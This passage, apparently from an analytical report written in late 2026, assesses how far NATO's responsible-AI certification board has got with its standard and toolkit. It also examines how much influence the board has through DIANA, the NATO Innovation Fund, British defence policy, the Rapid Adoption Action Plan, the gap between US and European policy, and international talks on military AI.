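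NATO's technology page, updated on 30 November 2026, still describes the board as NATO's focal point for responsible AI. The page's long timeline has only two entries about the board, one for the ministers' decision to create it and one for its first meeting. It lists no issued standard, although it includes the launch of a web portal in March 2026 and a pilot catalogue of new products that July. The timeline also omits the toolkit pilot, which NATO has reported elsewhere, so it is not a complete record of the board's work, and the board could have finished the standard without NATO adding it.

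NATO also plans another set of standards that may overlap with the board's. The Rapid Adoption Action Plan, which leaders endorsed in June 2025, aims for Allies to bring new products into their armed forces within 24 months. Under the plan, NATO is to create "standards of approval that build trust" in new technologies. On its page about the plan, NATO does not say whether the board will help write these standards or whether they will incorporate the Principles of Responsible Use.

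The evidence fits several explanations. The board may still be drafting its certification standard, NATO may have issued one internally, or the toolkit's assessment may have replaced the standard without an announcement. NATO's wording gives some support to the last explanation, since its descriptions of the board's work mentioned certification in 2023 but only an assessment and a toolkit in 2024 and 2025. An internal standard seems less likely, because NATO could have announced its completion without releasing the text. The table below compares NATO's promises with the latest public evidence.

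| Product | Due date | Latest evidence | Public status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification standard | End of 2023 | NATO reported work on standards in 2023, and NATO's November 2026 timeline shows no later step | Unpublished, and not known to be complete |
| Toolkit | None announced | NATO called it a pilot project in March 2026 | Unpublished |
| Self-assessments of Enterprise projects | "Periodically", according to NATO, with no start date | The pilot that began in 2024 includes an assessment | No published number or results |
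| Compliance with the standard across the Enterprise | Once the board issues the standard | None | Not known to have begun |

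## What influence does the board have on allied projects and international rules?

No public evidence shows that the board has changed an Allied weapon, a company's product or an international agreement. NATO's six Principles of Responsible Use are more widely used than the board's own work. For example, NATO's investment fund screens companies against them, and NATO wants test centres to check AI against them. But an organisation can apply the principles without using anything the board has produced, so a reference to them is not evidence of the board's influence.

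A start-up that developed the hypothetical ship-detection tool might join NATO's accelerator, raise money from the fund and sell the tool to an Ally's navy. Any of the three organisations could ask for a certificate under the board's standard, but neither the accelerator nor the fund is publicly known to do so.

### DIANA and its test centres

The Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA) is a NATO agency that runs competitions for companies whose technology has both civilian and military uses. AFCEA (2026) reported that in mid-2026 DIANA announced six challenges for its 2027 cohort, including autonomy for uncrewed systems and data processing for surveillance. The chosen companies join a six-month programme in January. The programme would be a good time to use the board's questions, because a start-up can still easily change its data or design.

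DIANA also has a network of affiliated test centres. In its 2024 AI strategy, NATO wanted to use them for testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) across the Alliance. Engineers divide this work in slightly different ways, but for the ship tool it would go roughly as follows:

- Testing: run the tool on footage and record what it finds and misses.
- Evaluation: judge what those results mean for the navy's task.
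- Verification: check that the developers built what the specification required.
- Validation: check that the tool meets the navy's needs in real conditions.

NATO also wrote that Allied testing facilities must be able to determine whether an AI application is safe to use and follows the principles. This requirement is the board's most promising chance for influence, since the facilities need a way to check compliance and the board's job is to produce one. A facility can measure how many boats a detection tool misses in fog, but it would also need something like the board's toolkit to check whether anyone is responsible for acting on a false alarm.

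The documented connection between DIANA and the board is a shared commitment to the principles. NATO neither told the centres to use the toolkit nor gave the board a role in their work.

### The NATO Innovation Fund

The NATO Innovation Fund is a €1 billion venture capital fund backed by a group of Allied governments. It invests in start-ups directly and through other funds. Its *NIF Responsible Investment Strategy* (2026), issued in June, names the board in an appendix, repeats the board's three aims and cites its founding summary. The link is thin, since the fund gives the board no part in its investment decisions and does not mention the toolkit or the certification standard.

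Instead, the fund has developed its own framework. Its staff consider whether an investment fits the fund's strategy, whether the technology could solve an important defence problem, how the company is run, what harm might result, and whether the company and its technology follow NATO's principles. After investing, the fund reviews responsible use every year and agrees an action plan with the company. The annual review also covers international law and the EU's AI Act.

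These checks could affect a start-up more directly than the board's work does, because the fund can refuse to invest. The fund gives no examples of companies that it turned down or that changed a product because of the checks, so their effect is unknown. The fund also plans to update its framework "in collaboration with NATO". It does not specify which part of NATO it means, though the board would be an obvious partner.

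### National defence bodies

The Allies develop nearly all of NATO's military capabilities themselves, so the board's wider influence depends on national bodies choosing to use its work. The clearest documented cooperation is with the United States on the toolkit, though the influence in that case ran mainly from Washington to NATO.

Britain has built its own system. Its Ministry of Defence adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2022 and a more detailed policy, JSP 936, in 2024. Each of the ministry's component organisations then nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer. The ministry's report *Laying the Groundwork* (October 2025) lists 17 such organisations, including the Army, the hydrographic office and the nuclear weapons company AWE.

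The officers make sure that their organisations have people and procedures for developing, testing and certifying AI systems, but do not do this work themselves. They also make sure that staff can report serious risks to their superiors. Every year, each officer submits a statement on whether the organisation follows the policy, with auditable evidence. Novel, contentious or high-risk applications may need approval from senior officials or ministers.

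A British project team therefore knows which senior officer is responsible for its organisation's procedures. NATO has not publicly identified equivalent officers in the bodies that make up the NATO Enterprise. Naming them would be fairly easy and would not require giving the board any new power over the Allies.

The British Ministry of Defence described its implementation of responsible AI as being at a "formative stage". Over half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, but all the officers' statements indicated a need for more qualified staff. Some organisations also wanted more consistent contract terms for suppliers. The ministry compiled these findings from the officers' own statements, which are useful evidence of how the organisations are preparing but do not show that any particular system became safer.

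The ministry does not mention the board in the report. It says its Defence AI Centre draws on "allied expertise" when writing guidance, which could include material from the board. But Britain set up its own AI ethics panel in 2021, before the board existed, and that panel has reviewed draft policies and real cases. The British system looks more like a parallel effort than a result of the board's work.

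### Could one Ally accept another's certification?

Johnson hoped that countries with aligned processes could accept each other's certified models, and this is the strongest practical argument for a common NATO process. Breaking Defense reported that Johnson had in mind joint operations, where countries must connect their systems quickly and trust what they are connecting to.

Acceptance would require more than a shared questionnaire. Suppose Norway certified the ship tool and Portugal wanted to use it. Portugal would need:

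- access to Norway's test records, which might be classified or belong to the supplier
- confidence in the people who did the checking, which is harder if the developers assessed themselves
- proof that it was getting the same version of the tool
- evidence that tests in Norwegian waters were a good guide to performance in the Atlantic
- its own legal review, because the two countries' obligations and intended uses might differ.

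Partial acceptance would be more realistic. Portugal could accept Norway's results for fog, run its own tests in heavy Atlantic swell and then carry out the legal review. That would still save time, and the board could help by specifying which records must accompany a certificate.

Frequent updates are a bigger problem. In its January 2026 strategy, the Pentagon said it wants vendors to be able to deploy their latest AI models within 30 days of public release. If an American system received a new model every few months, an Ally's acceptance of the original version could soon be out of date. The countries would have to agree which changes require a new test and which only need to be recorded.

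In NATO's *Rapid Adoption Action Plan* (2025), the Allies committed to speeding up "cross-recognition of certification standards" on a voluntary basis. They did not mention the board's standard, and no Ally is publicly known to have accepted another's AI certificate under that standard.

### The Rapid Adoption Action Plan

The Action Plan's 24-month limit, which leaders endorsed in June 2025, runs from identifying a need to integrating the new product into an Ally's forces. Allies aim to spend about three months of that on market research and no more than 12 on TEVV and integration. If the stages ran one after another, about nine months would remain for everything else, including the contract.

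The plan calls for accepting more "acquisition and procedural risks", but it also requires adoption to follow the Principles of Responsible Use. NATO did not explain how a team should show that it had followed the principles, and did not mention the board.

NATO's later reference to "standards of approval" most likely means the plan's Innovation Badges. A product can earn a badge through testing at places such as DIANA's centres or NATO's new Innovation Ranges. The six pilot ranges are in Latvia, Estonia, Finland, Sweden, Italy and the Netherlands. In the UK Defence Journal's *NATO races to build counter drone marketplace*, a senior NATO official described the badge as "not a certification" but an assurance from a trusted party about how a system performs.

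The badge therefore covers performance rather than process, which is the subject of the board's planned standard. A drone detector could earn a badge for accuracy even if nobody had documented where its training data came from. The badge and the standard could work well together, but NATO has not announced plans to combine them.

Two features of the ranges would help with mutual acceptance. Observers from one range are expected to attend tests at another to keep the methods consistent. Each badge also covers only the configuration NATO tested. Significant changes require a new test, though in May 2026 the Allies were still negotiating how large a change could be before the badge lapsed.

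NATO has moved faster here than on the board's standard. On 5 November 2026, less than 17 months after leaders endorsed the plan, NATO (2026) launched a marketplace for counter-drone technology. According to The Brussels Times' *NATO launches counter-drone tech marketplace to fast-track new defence capacities* (2026), it opened with 16 products from five companies, which Allies can buy without a further tender. It is easier to agree on whether a system stops drones than on whether its developers have dealt with bias, so the comparison is a little unfair to the board. But the marketplace also gives companies the prospect of sales as a reason to submit to testing, and the board has not publicly offered that.

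#### Does assurance speed up adoption?

The UK Ministry of Defence argues that clear policies give teams confidence to proceed, and reports that JSP 936 has made it easier for companies to understand what the ministry wants. It warns that without proper assurance, armed forces may use a system before it is safe, or wait too long and miss its benefits. A technology company working with NATO told Euronews (2025) that NATO's "stamp of approval" had helped it work with governments.

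The Pentagon's leaders see many existing checks as obstacles. In the January 2026 strategy, they listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where the department must remove "blockers". They also created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by law. Even in Britain, where the defence ministry favours assurance, the Army warned against "overly bureaucratic" governance.

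Both sides have a point, because whether assurance slows adoption depends largely on whether countries reuse each other's test results. A test takes time for the first country that runs it, but can save time for the next five if they accept the result. If all six repeat the test, assurance does slow adoption. Dropping checks on AI would not fix NATO's own long planning cycles, which the NATO official quoted by the UK Defence Journal identified as the main difficulty.

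### Have the United States and Europe parted ways?

A November 2026 brief by the International Centre for Defence and Security (ICDS) discusses the American turn away from the concerns behind NATO's AI strategy. It also describes a cultural gap over regulation, with Washington rejecting regulatory constraints and Europeans caring more about safe, transparent and accountable use. ICDS still argues that European Allies need to adopt military AI faster and be able to do so without American models.

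ICDS relies on two US documents. The first is the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now also calls itself, issued on 9 January. The second is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June. They differ considerably when set against NATO's principles:

| NATO principle | Pentagon strategy, January 2026 | Presidential memorandum, June 2026 |
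|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | AI contracts must permit "any lawful use" | AI must comply with the law and protect civil liberties |
| Responsibility and accountability | One accountable leader for each of seven priority projects | Commanders and agency heads remain accountable |
| Explainability and traceability | No general requirement | No explicit requirement, though agencies must verify and validate systems |
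| Reliability | Fewer obstacles from testing and certification | Systems must be "reliable" and "robust", with rigorous testing |
| Governability | No general requirement | Systems must be "steerable" and "controllable" |
| Bias mitigation | No "ideological 'tuning'" of models | No "ideological bias" |

The Pentagon strategy strongly supports ICDS's view. It states that "speed wins" and that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth redefined responsible AI as "objectively truthful" AI that the department uses securely and lawfully. That definition keeps NATO's principle of lawfulness but leaves out most of its other principles.

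The presidential memorandum fits the argument less well. In it, Trump called for faster adoption but also ordered officials to produce standard TEVV methods within 120 days and to prioritise research on making AI reliable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which is close to NATO's governability. It also requires agencies to align their existing policies with it, which should include the Pentagon's.

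Critics doubt that these assurances will have much effect. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the US privacy group EPIC, calls the memorandum's language on civil liberties "lip service". The US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned Hegseth that a rushed update of the department's rules on autonomous weapons could endanger American troops and allies, and asked what would reduce the risk if the Pentagon shortened testing. Members of Congress have drafted their own rules, but the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls the Senate version's prospects uncertain.

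The US administration argues for adopting military AI quickly because rivals are already deploying it with little concern for human oversight, so American caution would not prevent its use and could leave American forces at a disadvantage. Better AI could also protect troops and make strikes more precise, in which case delay would lead to more deaths. Commercial models improve so quickly that a force using last year's version loses much of the benefit. The administration also fears depending on a single supplier that could restrict or switch off a system during a war.

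These are good reasons to shorten procurement and avoid relying on one company, but weaker reasons to cut testing, since an unreliable targeting tool could itself endanger troops and civilians. The board already accepted part of the American argument in its founding summary, which warns against "unnecessary barriers". The White House used the same phrase in its memorandum, so the disagreement is largely about which barriers are necessary.

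Neither US document mentions NATO or renounces its principles, and the official quoted by the UK Defence Journal called the United States a "very big supporter" of the Action Plan. Still, the American shift gives European buyers more reason to ask for evidence that an American system follows NATO's principles, which makes a common standard more valuable. But if the standard needs the consent of all 32 Allies, as NATO decisions normally do, the United States could insist on a weak one.

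### International rules on military AI

NATO wants to influence rules beyond its own members. In its 2024 strategy, it planned to use its "convening power" to play a larger part in "shaping norms and standards". The board's founding summary lists building trust within the international community as an aim. However, NATO's published accounts of the board do not record it making a submission to an international negotiation or helping to draft an agreement.

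The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in The Hague in 2023. The Dutch government used the first one to launch a Global Commission of experts (GC REAIM), according to *The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli and Afina, 2025). The commission published its guidance, *Responsible by Design*, in September 2025. The third summit was held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. According to press reports, 35 of 85 countries signed its declaration, including Britain, France and Germany. The United States and China did not sign. The split is further evidence for ICDS's view. Because the United States is a NATO member, NATO could not present the declaration as a position shared by all its members.

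The United States launched its own legally non-binding Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states had endorsed it by late 2024. Its themes overlap with NATO's principles, including human responsibility, testing and the ability to switch systems off. Its current status in US policy is less certain, as neither the Pentagon strategy nor the presidential memorandum mentions it.

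NATO wrote in its 2024 strategy that responsible adoption should reflect the UN General Assembly's "landmark resolution on AI". That resolution, from March 2024, promotes trustworthy AI for sustainable development, as *Bytes and Battles* explains, and does not set rules for armed forces. The Assembly addressed military AI that December in Resolution 79/239, which invited views from states and others. The UN's disarmament research institute responded with *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and Its Implications*, by Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues. A follow-up resolution in 2025 called for informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026. Separately, states have been discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where an expert group had until 2026 to work out elements of a possible agreement.

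The board could still influence these talks indirectly. Some of its members may also advise their governments on UN negotiations or REAIM, though outsiders cannot trace this without knowing who they are. A published standard would probably have more influence, because diplomats could cite it as an example of how 32 countries turn broad principles into checks.

In November 2024, the NATO Parliamentary Assembly adopted Resolution 495, on "harnessing opportunities of the responsible use" of AI in the military domain. The Assembly is made up of members of Allied parliaments and is institutionally separate from NATO. Its resolutions are recommendations, which can put political pressure on governments but are not binding on them or the board.
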